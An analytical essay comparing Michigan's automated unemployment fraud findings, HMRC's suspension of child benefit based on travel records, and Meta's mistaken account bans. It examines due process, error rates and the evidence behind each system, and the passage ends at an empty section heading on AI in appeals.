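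The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals among cases in which staff were involved. Spreading wages over a quarter accounted for 72% of them. In another 15%, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, and in 7.5% it already had information that had arrived after the decision.

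In most of the reversals in the final review, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They did not owe the penalty, but they might still have to repay the benefits. When the error came from averaging wages, the agency reversed the finding unless the employer supplied weekly wages. Employers often failed to do so, and some of those claimants may have lied. The figures therefore measure how often the agency lacked grounds for a fraud penalty, but they do not establish even a minimum number of people who had done nothing wrong.

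Appeals resolved only 4,955 cases from the period, about 7% of the total. The final review covered 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed, and the agency reversed 70% of them. The small number of appeals was therefore a poor indicator of the findings' accuracy.

The agency said it would refund $20.8 million. That amount doesn't cover all the harm, since it excludes the costs of some claimants' bankruptcies. It is also less than the agency had demanded, because the agency had collected nothing in many of the cases it reversed. Its penalty and interest fund had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. Some of that money came from people who had committed fraud, but a fourfold penalty gave the agency a financial reason not to look closely for mistakes.

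### Notice, reasons and a hearing before loss

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states to take life, liberty or property "without due process of law". Courts count unemployment benefits, wages and tax refunds as property. Before taking any of these, a state must normally tell the person what it intends to do, give reasons specific enough to answer and offer a chance to be heard. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), for example, the Supreme Court required a hearing before an agency cut off welfare payments.

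How much process a state owes depends on a test from another Supreme Court case, *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A court weighs the private interest at stake, the risk of error under the existing procedure and the likely value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. In *Mathews* itself the Court ruled for the government, letting it stop disability benefits before a full hearing, partly because such decisions usually rested on written medical reports.

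The private interest in Michigan was large. An unemployed person could lose her income and owe penalties equal to several years of savings. People who had since found work could lose wages or tax refunds, which was still serious but less desperate than losing a last source of income.

The risk of error was extreme, and some of the missing safeguards were simple. If the agency had told Rosa that it believed she earned $700 in a particular week, she could have sent her pay slips. Given only a vague question about eligibility, she would not have known what to disprove. The fraud finding also depended on what she knew and intended, which a multiple-choice form establishes much less reliably than medical reports establish a disability.

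In its 2021 ruling in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that the agency only had to add a basic reason for its suspicion to a form letter. The court found that the agency gained little, if anything, by leaving the reason out. The forms it used before MiDAS gave specific facts.

The legal scholar Danielle Citron described this kind of failure in *Technological Due Process* (2008), five years before MiDAS began. She argued that government software blurs the line between making rules and deciding cases, and so escapes the safeguards for both. Programmers can change a policy while translating it into code, without the public debate that a new regulation would require. The software then applies the changed policy to people who cannot find out how it reached its decision. Citron also criticized the *Mathews* test for comparing the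 cost of a safeguard with its value in a typical single case, because an expert who finds one software error can correct thousands of decisions.

She proposed that agencies keep audit trails, which record the facts and rules behind each decision. She also proposed that hearing officers learn about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily, and explain how far they relied on the computer. Under her proposals, agencies would test their software, publish its source code and let the public comment on policies before programmers encode them. People would continue to make decisions that call for discretion.

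Several of these remedies would have addressed problems in Michigan. Testing MiDAS on a few claimants with known weekly pay would have exposed the averaging error. An audit trail would have helped at appeal hearings. According to Batchelder, claimants arrived there not knowing what they had to disprove because the records in MiDAS were not available. But an audit trail doesn't help someone who never hears of the decision, and publishing the code would not have made a claimant's silence better evidence of fraud. The 44% reversal rate in cases with investigators suggests that keeping people in charge helps only if they look for evidence of their own.

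### The cost of hearings and the cost of fraud

Defenders of automation can fairly reply that individual hearings are slow and expensive, and that fraud takes money from the funds that support honest claimants. Michigan's backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). WKAR's *Final audit of unemployment agency finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023) reports more than $245 million in payments on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022, some of them to people in prison. The Detroit Free Press' *Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency paid up to $8.5B to fraudulent claims* gives a far higher estimate for fraud during the pandemic.

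These losses justify searching for fraud, but not deciding automatically that someone committed it. The agency could have used MiDAS to pick out suspicious claims and then asked for weekly wages. CSG had suggested that the software recommend decisions for an examiner to review. Due process doesn't require a hearing for every flagged claim. If the agency sends a clear notice, many people will explain the discrepancy or admit the mistake, and only the disputed cases need a judge.

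The argument from speed is also weak for old claims. A bank has only a moment to stop a fraudulent card payment, but MiDAS was often examining benefits paid years earlier, and state law at the time gave the agency six years to issue a finding. Waiting a few more weeks for pay records would not have added to those losses, although delay can cost the agency money when a suspected claimant is still receiving benefits.

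Despite the automation, staff eventually had to re-examine all 62,784 uncontested cases individually, after the agency had already seized money in some of them. The backlog of appeals also peaked while the automated findings were in full use. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that a later audit of a 20-month period found the agency had set penalties for real fraud too low at least 49% of the time. The auditors blamed incorrect programming of the agency's fraud detection software.

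### What the courts decided

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. That November, the US Department of Labor found that the practice had violated federal law. The state settled an earlier lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, by agreeing to suspend collection under the automated system and review the findings, as the agency announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Michigan later outlawed fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies.

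Claimants who wanted compensation had more trouble. Patti Jo Cahoo and four others sued agency officials and contractors in federal court in 2017. Qualified immunity protects officials in such cases from paying damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit let the due-process claim proceed. It refused to let the officials blame the software, remarking that "MiDAS did not create itself," but at that stage it had to accept the plaintiffs' allegations as true.

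By 2023 the District Court had declined to let the plaintiffs represent everyone affected, and the appeal concerned only four claimants and two supervisors. The Sixth Circuit ruled for the supervisors by two votes to one. The evidence indicated that the four had lost money only months or years after the agency sent its notices and offered an appeal, and the majority knew of no earlier case that clearly ruled against such a procedure. The majority did not decide whether the notices were constitutional, but it agreed that it made no sense to let software judge a claimant's intent or to spread income over a quarter. Judge Batchelder dissented. She thought the loss occurred when the agency issued the finding, so the questionnaire was the only process the claimants received beforehand, and she would have sent the case to a jury.

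Claimants had more success under Michigan's constitution. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), former claimants accused the agency of violating the state's due-process guarantee. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people can sue the state for damages over such violations if the law offers no other adequate remedy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). The decision came seven years after the suit began and allowed about 40,000 workers to seek damages. In October 2022 the state agreed to settle for $20 million.

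### Where constitutional due process stops

The Fourteenth Amendment restricts the states and the Fifth Amendment similarly restricts the federal government, but neither normally applies to a private company acting on its own behalf. A customer whose bank declines her card, or a user whose social network closes her account, has no constitutional right to notice, reasons or a hearing from the company. She has to rely on her contract or on legislation, such as the European rules that give users of online platforms a right to reasons and an appeal.

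The Constitution can apply to a private company that helps a state exercise its powers. FAST and CSG, which had helped Michigan build and run a system that took people's property, argued that they were not state actors. The District Court rejected that defence and left the claims against them for trial. An insurance company that treated an unanswered email from its own customer as proof of fraud might be sued under contract or consumer law, but not for violating due process.

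## UK child benefit stopped on the strength of travel records, 2024–2026

Between August and October 2025, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, suspended child benefit for 23,794 claimants because travel records suggested they had left the country. It later accepted that about three in five of them were eligible. The exercise used data matching, not machine learning. The Home Office, which is responsible for Britain's borders, compared HMRC's list of claimants with airline passenger records and returned the names of people who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

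Child benefit goes to about 6.9 million families and costs £13.3 billion a year. Claimants must normally live in the UK. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, explains that HMRC may have no contact with a family between the first claim for a baby and the child's sixteenth birthday. If the family emigrates without reporting it, the payments can continue for years. HMRC's older checks mostly found people who had told another part of HMRC that they were leaving.

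### A departure with no recorded return

HMRC tried to find people who were claiming child benefit from abroad by looking for a recorded flight out of the UK with no recorded flight back. Airlines send the Home Office passengers' details before each international flight, so the records include people who then cancelled or missed the plane. The UK collects no border-control data on people leaving, and the systems the Home Office uses to share data don't hold its border records of people arriving.

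Many people who still lived in the UK therefore looked like emigrants. A parent who cancelled a holiday because a child was ill could have a departure on record and no return. So could a family that flew to France and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel, because the matching covered only flights. People in Northern Ireland could fly out of Belfast, land in Dublin on the way back and drive home across an open border. In other cases the travel record was wrong or belonged to somebody else.

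HMRC knew about most of these gaps. The Home Office had advised HMRC that the data could not establish where anyone lived and was only a starting point for further enquiries.

### How the payroll check moved to the end

The law that let the two departments share data required a pilot, which ran from March to December 2024. HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and got back 4,262 apparent absences. HMRC removed 79 for simple reasons, such as the claimant having died or already being under investigation. Experienced staff then checked the rest in the payroll system, through which employers report wages and deduct tax, and dropped 527 people (12% of the matches) who appeared to have a continuing job in the UK. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 and found 61% ineligible.

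HMRC planned to use experienced staff from another benefit for the 2025 rollout, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. The payroll check takes some judgement. A company director, for example, can draw a British salary while living elsewhere, and an occupational pension may look like a wage. At a workshop in May 2025, operational staff and analysts decided that the check was too complicated for the temporary staff to do at the start, and moved it to the end of the process. HMRC had put no senior official in charge of the exercise, and nobody formally assessed how the change would affect eligible families.

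The matching period also changed by accident. The pilot had looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but the rollout covered five years, and HMRC noticed the difference only after the rollout began. The longer period brought in parents whose child had been born after the absence ended.

| | 2024 pilot | 2025 rollout | 2026 restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel records | Flights | Flights | Flights, ferries and Channel Tunnel trains |
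| Payroll check | Before any contact | After suspension | Before any contact |
| Payment suspended | With the first letter | With the first letter | After a month without a reply |
| Questions for travellers to Europe | 14 | More than 70 | 15 at first |
| Enquiries opened | 3,656 | 23,794 | Almost 4,100 by 27 July 2026 |
| Found ineligible | 61% | 39% of closed cases | Almost half of about 650 closed cases |

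HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not automate these decisions, because a member of staff decided on each suspension. But in the 2025 rollout, staff suspended payments before anyone had checked the payroll records or heard from the claimant. They had little evidence beyond the match with travel records, so their involvement gave families little protection.

### What a second source can correct

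Payroll records are a useful check on travel records because their errors have different causes. If a claimant comes home by ferry, the flight data has no record of the return, but the employer still reports their wages each month. When the two sources disagree, a continuing job in Britain is good evidence that the flight data missed a return.

HMRC brought back a simplified payroll check at the end of October 2025 and trained the new temporary staff to carry it out. By mid-November it had automatically restored 5,327 payments. The staff could evidently do a simplified check, and HMRC could have designed one before it suspended any payments.

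By April 2026, HMRC had found 9,010 claimants ineligible and confirmed 8,829 as eligible through its enquiries, and had cleared another 5,327 using payroll records. About 39% of the decided cases were therefore ineligible. By a rough estimate, if HMRC had checked payroll records before stopping payments, that share would have been about 51%, and 38% of the eligible claimants would have kept their payments throughout.

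The other 62% would still have been suspended. The payroll system doesn't cover self-employed people, and a parent who stays at home with small children has no wages to report. A payroll record can show that someone probably lives in Britain, but the lack of one is hardly evidence that they have left. Checking payroll first therefore concentrates the remaining errors on people without an employer, who include many parents of young children. HMRC is looking at self-assessment tax returns, border entry data and credit reference records as further checks, but has not yet found another source that reliably helps.

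In its press release, the National Audit Office put the number of eligible claimants who lost payments without warning at "over 8,000". That figure appears to be the 8,829 whom HMRC confirmed as eligible through enquiries. It leaves out the 5,327 people cleared by the payroll check, whose payments HMRC had also suspended. In total, 14,156 eligible people lost payments, or 59% of all those suspended. The press release gives that percentage only in a note.

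HMRC's own total has since risen slightly. In a letter to the House of Commons Treasury Committee, Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, said HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases from the rollout by 27 July 2026, with 14,400 claimants eligible and 9,300 ineligible.

### Nine in ten wrong in Northern Ireland

HMRC opened 826 of these enquiries in Northern Ireland and found 744 of the claimants eligible. Only 10% of the flags there were correct, compared with about 40% in the rest of the UK. Northern Ireland accounted for under 4% of the cases, so its results barely affected the national average.

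Members of the Treasury Committee asked why the pilot had not exposed the problem. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, replied that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases in Northern Ireland, which may have been too few for anyone to notice the problem (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

Across the whole pilot, 54% of the matches that HMRC investigated turned out to be ineligible. At that rate, about 75 of the 140 people in Northern Ireland would have been ineligible, compared with about 14 if the flags there were as poor as they were in the rollout. A difference that large would have been clear even in a group of 140 if HMRC had counted Northern Ireland separately. Dublin airport is convenient for much of Northern Ireland, which was another reason to check.

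HMRC now excludes claimants in Northern Ireland from the checks if they left the UK through the Republic of Ireland. When the checks restarted, HMRC excluded everyone in Northern Ireland, but in April 2026 it brought back those travelling to other destinations after finding that their rate of ineligible claims was similar to the rest of the UK's. The remaining exception is narrow, based on the route that made travel records unreliable and not on where people live. It may still not cover a family that flies from Belfast to Spain and returns through Dublin.

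### Proving that you never left

In the 2025 rollout, HMRC suspended the payment the same day it wrote to the claimant, who then had a month to prove she lived in the UK. The standard letter asked for tickets for the return journey, three months of bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary of medical records from a doctor.

Part of this evidence did not exist for some of the people most likely to be flagged by mistake. Someone who cancelled a trip has no return ticket, and someone who drove home from Dublin has no ticket for the border crossing. Others had to ask a school or doctor's surgery for letters, and their payments stayed suspended while they waited.

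HMRC sent a longer letter to everyone flagged on a journey to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). It ran to 14 pages and asked more than 70 questions, including 27 about the claimant's partner. Some people who move between Britain and these countries keep their right to child benefit under the Withdrawal Agreement, the treaty that set the terms of Britain's exit from the EU, and HMRC had found during the pilot that it needed more information to identify them. A British family back from a week in Spain got the same questions as a family that had moved there. HMRC could not say how many people received the longer letter but believes that they were the majority. It had not tested the form or consulted its own customer service specialists.

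Before the rollout, HMRC had assessed the effect on eligible claimants as a "small additional administrational burden". It compared this with asking every family to confirm its eligibility periodically. That comparison favours using travel data, since the rollout affected about one family in 290 and regular confirmation would inconvenience all 6.9 million, but it omits the loss of income. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children receives £44.95 a week, so it would be about £360 short after eight weeks. HMRC backdated the payments when it restored them, but this did little to help families with bills due in the meantime.

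There is a reasonable argument for asking the claimant for proof, because she knows where she lives, HMRC does not, and the law makes her responsible for reporting a move. This justifies asking her a question, but it does less to justify demanding evidence of a job that HMRC could look up in its own records, or stopping the money before she has had time to answer.

### What HMRC did when people complained

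HMRC became aware of the problem in mid-October 2025, as calls increased and newspapers began to report individual cases. Within two to four weeks it had stopped opening new enquiries, restored the payroll check, set up a dedicated telephone team and given everyone four more weeks to reply. It also let people confirm by telephone that they lived in the UK, without sending documents. This was a fast correction for a government, and far faster than in Michigan, where the automated findings continued for two years.

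The response was still too slow for many families because HMRC had expanded the exercise so quickly. HMRC opened only about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks, then between 1,400 and 5,200 a week from mid-September. The weekly total peaked at 5,240 in the week beginning 20 October, after the problems had become apparent. Claimants had a month to reply, so most people in this expansion lost their payments before HMRC could have learned much from the first batches.

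Complaints gave little warning. HMRC noted that complaints about child benefit overall had not increased, although it eventually handled more than 22,500 calls from people affected by the rollout. By April 2026 it had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation, an average of about £63. HMRC has cited the low totals as a sign of limited harm, but it compensated only people who could show financial loss or distress, and many parents may have been content to get their payments back without pursuing the matter further.

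### How 8% became 41%

The rollout looked like a near-total failure at the end of 2025 but a moderate success two months later. These are HMRC's corrected figures, from Marks's letter.

| Month | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open | Ineligible share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 | 19% |
| November | 10,800 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 8% |
| December | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8% |
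| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 5,700 | 27% |
| February | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 41% |
| July (to 27 July) | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 39% |

HMRC closed the easy cases first, using payroll records and phone calls to clear thousands of people in November. Nearly all of them were eligible, because those methods could only identify eligible people. Beyond the Vote (2025), a site that summarises parliamentary documents, reports that HMRC planned to finish writing to the remaining claimants by the end of November and give them four more weeks. In December, when many claimants were still within their extended deadline, HMRC found almost nobody ineligible.

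After the deadlines for replying passed, HMRC closed about 9,500 cases in January and February and found about 8,600 more people ineligible, roughly 90% of those it decided. HMRC's rule was to end payments to anyone who did not reply, so missing replies must account for part of this rise and may account for most of it.

The closest available figure to a count comes from the 13 January 2026 hearing, where Marks told the Treasury Committee that 5,600 cases were still open because the claimants had not responded to letters or phone calls, and that HMRC therefore deemed them to have left the country. If HMRC later found all 5,600 ineligible, they would make up about 65% of the increase in January and February.

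That percentage is only a rough guide, because the figures Marks gave at the hearing were wrong. He said that by the end of December 17,048 claimants had been confirmed as eligible and 5,600 cases were still open. The corrected figures are 12,800 and 10,000. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) attributes the mistake to HMRC staff counting cases that had been assessed but never opened. The 5,600 may include some cases that should not have been counted and leave out other claimants who had not replied.

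Neither Marks's table nor the National Audit Office's breakdown separates people who failed to reply from people whose answers showed that they had moved. The minister responsible for HMRC said in answer to a parliamentary question that HMRC held no breakdown of the types of error and fraud among those it had found non-compliant (Tomlinson, 2026, *Child Benefit*). The share of the 9,300 ineligible findings based on a failure to reply is therefore unknown.

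The 8% and the 41% describe the same group of people at different times. In January the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said that only about 5% of the people checked had made fraudulent claims, and called this "a lot of pain to have gone through". Marks answered that the figure would probably settle between 30% and 50%. His forecast proved more accurate than her reading of the interim numbers, partly because HMRC's own rule was to find people ineligible if they did not answer its letters.

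### What silence proves

A failure to reply is better evidence here than it was in Michigan, where the unemployment agency treated silence as proof of deliberate lying. A family that has emigrated may never see a letter sent to its old address and has little reason to answer if it does, while a family still in Britain has a reason to reply, particularly once the money has stopped. Even a parent who missed the letter would probably notice the missing payment after a few weeks.

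A claimant's failure to reply to HMRC is weaker evidence of emigration when many residents also fail to reply. Suppose HMRC writes to 1,000 claimants, 500 of whom have left the country, and 90% of those who left don't reply. If 20% of the residents don't reply either, the claimants who don't reply include 450 emigrants and 100 residents, so 82% of them have left.

If HMRC used a longer form and half of the residents gave up on it, the group that didn't reply would grow to 700, of whom only 64% would have left the UK. HMRC would record 150 more people as ineligible although nobody else had emigrated, and fraud detection would seem to have improved only because eligible parents gave up on the form. A high rate of ineligible findings is therefore poor evidence that a process works if the process counts people who don't reply as ineligible.

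HMRC also ended payments to people who did not respond in the 2024 pilot, so an unknown part of the pilot's 61% comes from non-responses. HMRC took the high percentage as confirmation that it was right to suspend payments immediately. It may have been right about most of those claimants, but the result could not distinguish families who had moved abroad from families still in the UK who had not opened their post.

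Later challenges show that some of the findings were wrong. By April 2026, HMRC had reopened 507 rollout cases through mandatory reconsideration, in which it reviews a decision at the claimant's request. Claimants can then appeal. Between March and July the number of ineligible claimants fell by about 300, largely because people supplied more evidence. That is about 3% of the ineligible findings, but it includes only people who learned of the decision and contested it. Checking a random sample of uncontested cases against school rolls or border entry records would give a much better estimate of how many findings were wrong.

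The findings of eligibility have errors too. HMRC accepted a phone call as proof, and its hurried payroll check was less thorough than the one in the pilot, so some people who had left the UK may have kept their benefit. The National Audit Office thinks the telephone option probably lowered the standard of evidence, and HMRC believes this explains why it found a smaller share ineligible than in the pilot. The 39% found ineligible could be too high because some residents did not reply, or too low because some emigrants were accepted as eligible by phone.

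### The money, and the price of a month's notice

HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million. Even if many of the claimants who never replied were wrongly judged ineligible, thousands of people were probably receiving a benefit they were no longer entitled to, and HMRC's earlier checks had missed them. Families flagged by travel data are much more likely to be ineligible than families picked at random. In the pilot, the data flagged about 2% of claimants, and by HMRC's count more than half of those it investigated were ineligible. Other child benefit checks, which also start from some sign of risk, found error or fraud in about 50% of cases.

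The £60 million is about £6,300 for each of the roughly 9,500 claimants whom HMRC then expected to find ineligible. An average family receives about £1,900 a year, so the estimate must cover more than three years of payments per claim, not just the months of the rollout. It also treats every finding of ineligibility as correct, so if HMRC wrongly ended the benefit of a family that still lived in Britain but had not replied, the money withheld would count as a saving.

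HMRC originally forecast savings of £366 million over five years and about £14 for every pound spent, including the results of some smaller checks. Marks now expects the savings to be lower, and HMRC planned to publish a new estimate with the autumn 2026 Budget.

None of this required HMRC to suspend payments without notice. The average family receives about £160 a month. Paying the 9,300 ineligible claimants for one more month, while they had a chance to reply, would have cost about £1.5 million, or 2.5% of the estimated savings, and HMRC could have tried to recover the money afterwards. On these figures, each month of suspension withheld about £2.3 million from the 14,400 eligible claimants, more than it withheld from the ineligible ones.

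Giving notice before suspending payments would be harder to justify if the flags were much more accurate. If 95% of flagged claimants had left the country, most payments made during a month's notice would be wrong, though the other 5% would still have a strong claim to be asked first. Suspension may also prompt replies from people who ignore letters, but HMRC can get those replies without suspending everybody by writing first and stopping payments only to those who don't respond.

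### The restart

Under the process that began in March 2026, HMRC checks payroll records and other internal data before it contacts anyone, and excludes parents whose child was born after the absence. The remaining claimants have a month to respond, and their payments continue during that time. If they don't respond, HMRC suspends the benefit, so they miss a payment, and writes again. They then have another month to reply before HMRC makes a decision, and it can end the claim if they still don't.

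The first form has 15 questions, and people can skip those that do not apply to them. Someone who did not travel as planned can sign a declaration but must still provide evidence of living in the UK. HMRC no longer asks for letters from schools or doctors. It sends the 70-question form only to people whose first answers suggest they may have rights under the Withdrawal Agreement. Since April, claimants have been able to send documents online.

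HMRC began with 50 new enquiries a week, had a separate team check how staff handled every case, and phoned claimants to find out whether they understood the letters. This gave it a chance to find problems before they affected thousands of people, a chance it did not have during the rapid expansion of 2025.

By 27 July 2026, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new process and closed about 650. Almost half of the claimants in the closed enquiries were ineligible. Marks contrasts this with 39% in the rollout, but that figure includes the 5,327 people cleared by the late payroll check. In the restart, HMRC removes such people before it opens an enquiry. Excluding them from the rollout's figure raises it to about 51%, so there is no sign yet that the restart's enquiries are better at finding ineligible claimants.

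The restart's figure may also change a lot, because about five in six of its cases were still open. In the rollout, the ineligible share of closed cases more than doubled between October and July as people who had not replied ran out of time. That could happen again, or the reminders and simpler form could prompt more eligible families to reply and keep the share down.

Comparing the three stages cannot isolate the effect of any one change. Between the pilot and the rollout, HMRC moved the payroll check, lengthened the form, used less experienced staff, accepted evidence by telephone and extended the matching period from one year to five. For the restart, it changed the travel data, the exclusions, the deadlines and the form all at once. To measure the effect of a month's notice or a shorter form, HMRC would have to randomly assign similar claimants to different versions and then find out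 where those who did not reply were living.

Claimants keep their payments if HMRC uses payroll records to clear them before writing to them, or if they answer within the month. It is harder to predict whether the enquiries themselves will become more accurate. Marks says that HMRC is working with the Home Office on looking further back for absences, to make up some of the lost savings. The accidental five-year search in 2025 flagged parents for time they spent abroad before their children were born, and HMRC has promised safeguards against opening enquiries into absences that ended before the claim began.

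## Meta's account bans and automated appeals, 2025–2026

When Meta closes a Facebook or Instagram account, the owner can lose years of photographs, messages and contacts, and sometimes a business. From the spring of 2025, tens of thousands of users complained that Meta had banned them by mistake, often for alleged child sexual exploitation. Meta restored some of these accounts after journalists asked about them. It publishes estimates of how many posts it wrongly removes, but these don't show how many of its bans are mistakes.

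### How Meta decides to close an account

When Meta removes a post for breaking its rules, it may also add a strike to the account. It finds such posts partly with learned models, but the penalties for strikes are a fixed rule, and Meta's *Restricting accounts* gives this scale for Facebook:

| Strikes | Usual penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 | Warning |
| 2–6 | Temporary loss of some features, such as posting in groups |
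| 7 | One day without posting or commenting |
| 8 | Three days |
| 9 | Seven days |
| 10 or more | 30 days |

Strikes expire after a year. According to Meta's *Counting strikes*, most violations don't earn a strike if the post is more than 90 days old. People who keep breaking the rules eventually lose their accounts, but Meta doesn't publish the exact number of strikes this takes. Meta made its scale of penalties more lenient in 2023, after advisers and civil rights auditors asked for more proportionate penalties, according to *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* (2023).

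Meta can disable an account with no earlier strikes for a single severe violation, such as posting child abuse images. Meta's *Disabling accounts* says the company may also act on signals such as liking or saving violating content, or belonging to a group it removed for severe violations. Schneider's *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts* (2025) reports that until July 2025, users could lose only some features for liking or saving such content. These signals are weaker evidence than a post, since someone can belong to a large group without seeing everything its members share.

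Meta may also close an account because of its links to others. Its *Account Integrity* policy allows it to disable accounts that have the same owner as a banned one, or a "close linkage" with a network of violators. This stops banned people from carrying on under another name, but a mistaken ban can also spread to a person's other accounts. ABC7 News' *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts* reports that Charles Fossett-Lee, who owns a children's gym in California, lost the gym's accounts, a personal account and an account for a dog. The link can also be false. SiliconANGLE (2023) described spam accounts on Instagram that had somehow become linked to strangers' Facebook profiles. When Meta banned the spam accounts, the strangers lost their profiles too.

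Strikes protect most users from random mistakes. Suppose someone publishes 500 posts a year, and Meta wrongly removes one post in 1,000 and adds a strike each time. That person's chance of reaching ten strikes within a year is far below one in a million. Under a rule that bans people for a single violation, about 5,000 of every million users who post that often would lose their accounts each year, even if the filter made only one mistake in 100,000 posts.

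A strike system protects atypical legitimate users much less, because their posts keep resembling violations. If a swimwear shop made 500 posts in a year and Meta had a 2% chance of wrongly removing each one, the shop would have a better than even chance of reaching ten strikes, unless it won some appeals.

### Legitimate users who look like violators

When a hacker breaks the rules from a stolen account, the owner can be banned for a violation someone else committed. The New York Times' *What Happened When Meta Used A.I. to Ban Accounts* (2026) includes the case of Athenia Rodney, who runs JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States. Hackers seized her accounts, and Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026). She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade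 Commission and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the Times intervened.

Businesses can look suspicious because of what they do or what they are called. A children's gym, for example, naturally posts pictures of children. An event promoter lost his accounts for alleged "violence and incitement", although the columnist who took up his case had seen nothing violent in his work except toy weapons (Tims, in *Banned from Instagram with no right of appeal*). According to OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Lawyer Named Mark Zuckerberg* (2025), Meta's system repeatedly misidentified a lawyer who shares a name with the company's chief executive as an impostor and disabled his business page.

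Ordinary personal photographs may also trigger bans, though this is harder to confirm because Meta often does not name the post. Lucia (a pseudonym), a 21-year-old in Texas, wondered whether she was banned for a picture of herself and a friend of the same age in bikini tops (BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*). In 2024, Instagram suspended the accounts of parents in South Korea who shared pictures of their children. Asia Business Daily's *Trying to Block Minors Backfires* suggests that the software mistook the child in the photographs for the account holder and so concluded that the user was under 14. Parents advised each other to use their own faces as profile pictures and to write "account run by mom".

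### The bans of 2025

Meta has good reason to search for child exploitation, because a missed violation can leave a child in danger. Meta says that in the last quarter of 2025 it sent more than 2.6 million reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that collects them, and that over 2 million of these concerned shared images or videos of abuse.

South Korea's communications regulator connects the wave of mistaken bans to tighter enforcement. Digital Today reports that Meta had stepped up its monitoring since 2024, and that in May and June 2025 it permanently suspended many accounts unrelated to child protection. MLex's *Meta faces probe in South Korea over alleged mass Instagram-account suspensions* (2026) reports that the regulator opened a formal investigation in February 2026.

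Meta described the problem differently in different places. In June 2025, a South Korean lawmaker passed on a message in which the company admitted that "some user accounts have been excessively suspended" and promised to restore them (Asia Business Daily's *My Post Is Pornography?*). The BBC reports that Meta acknowledged wrongly banning some Facebook Groups but denied any wider problem.

Some individual cases are well documented because Meta reversed the ban. David, from Aberdeen, lost his Instagram, Facebook and Messenger accounts on 4 June 2025, and Meta rejected his appeal. According to Arise News' *Meta AI Under Fire Over Vile Child Exploitation Accusations*, Meta restored his account and apologised within hours of journalists raising his case on 3 July. Lucia regained access about seven hours after the BBC contacted Meta. Duncan Edmonstone, who has stage four lung cancer, lost access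 to his patient support groups for 12 days over an alleged breach of cybersecurity rules.

Ryan, a former teacher in London, lost his Instagram account in May over alleged child exploitation. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and confirmed the ban. Instagram apologised and restored the account at the end of July. Hours after the BBC asked about his experience, Meta banned him again, this time from Facebook as well. He recovered the Facebook account two days later but remained locked out of Instagram.

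If the BBC's information is right, a person repeated the software's mistake in Ryan's case, so human review alone would not have protected him. His second ban suggests that a successful appeal corrects one decision but may not stop the system from flagging the same person again. Similarly, Meta restored the accounts of a Dutch dress shop owner, then suspended her personal one again five minutes later.

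### Complaints that nobody has checked

These reversals are good evidence that Meta's ordinary appeals process missed some obvious mistakes. But they are little help in estimating how common the mistakes are, because journalists choose cases that look wrong and Meta gives those cases an extra review that other users don't get.

For most other complaints, the only public evidence is the user's own testimony. In The Daily Wire's *This Mom's Last Post Was a Family Walk*, a mother said that Instagram rejected her appeal in six minutes. In CTV News' *Albertans among users frustrated over suspended Instagram accounts*, a Calgary DJ said that he had waited about 130 days for an answer. Jasmine Ault, in Toronto, lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile in September 2026 and said that Meta closed her appeal within minutes, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026). Another Toronto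 woman was locked out of Instagram after she tried to recover her daughter's blocked account, according to Foran's *This Toronto woman was kicked off Instagram and she doesn’t know why* (2026). Meta may have linked the two accounts, but nobody has established that.

Some of these people may have broken a rule, and someone who had shared abuse images would probably deny it too. But an innocent user can't refute an accusation without knowing which post it is about. SMEX, a digital rights group that helps users in West Asia and North Africa, reports that several suspended users could not open the page that lists their violations.

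Petitions are even weaker evidence. By July 2026, more than 60,000 people had signed one asking Meta to explain its bans and have humans review appeals, but the signatures do not establish how many of the signers Meta had wrongly banned. The group that started the petition, People Over Platforms, also has an interest in the subject because it offers an account recovery service, according to a Chinese account of the Times report (凤凰网科技, *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位*, 2026).

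### More AI in enforcement and appeals

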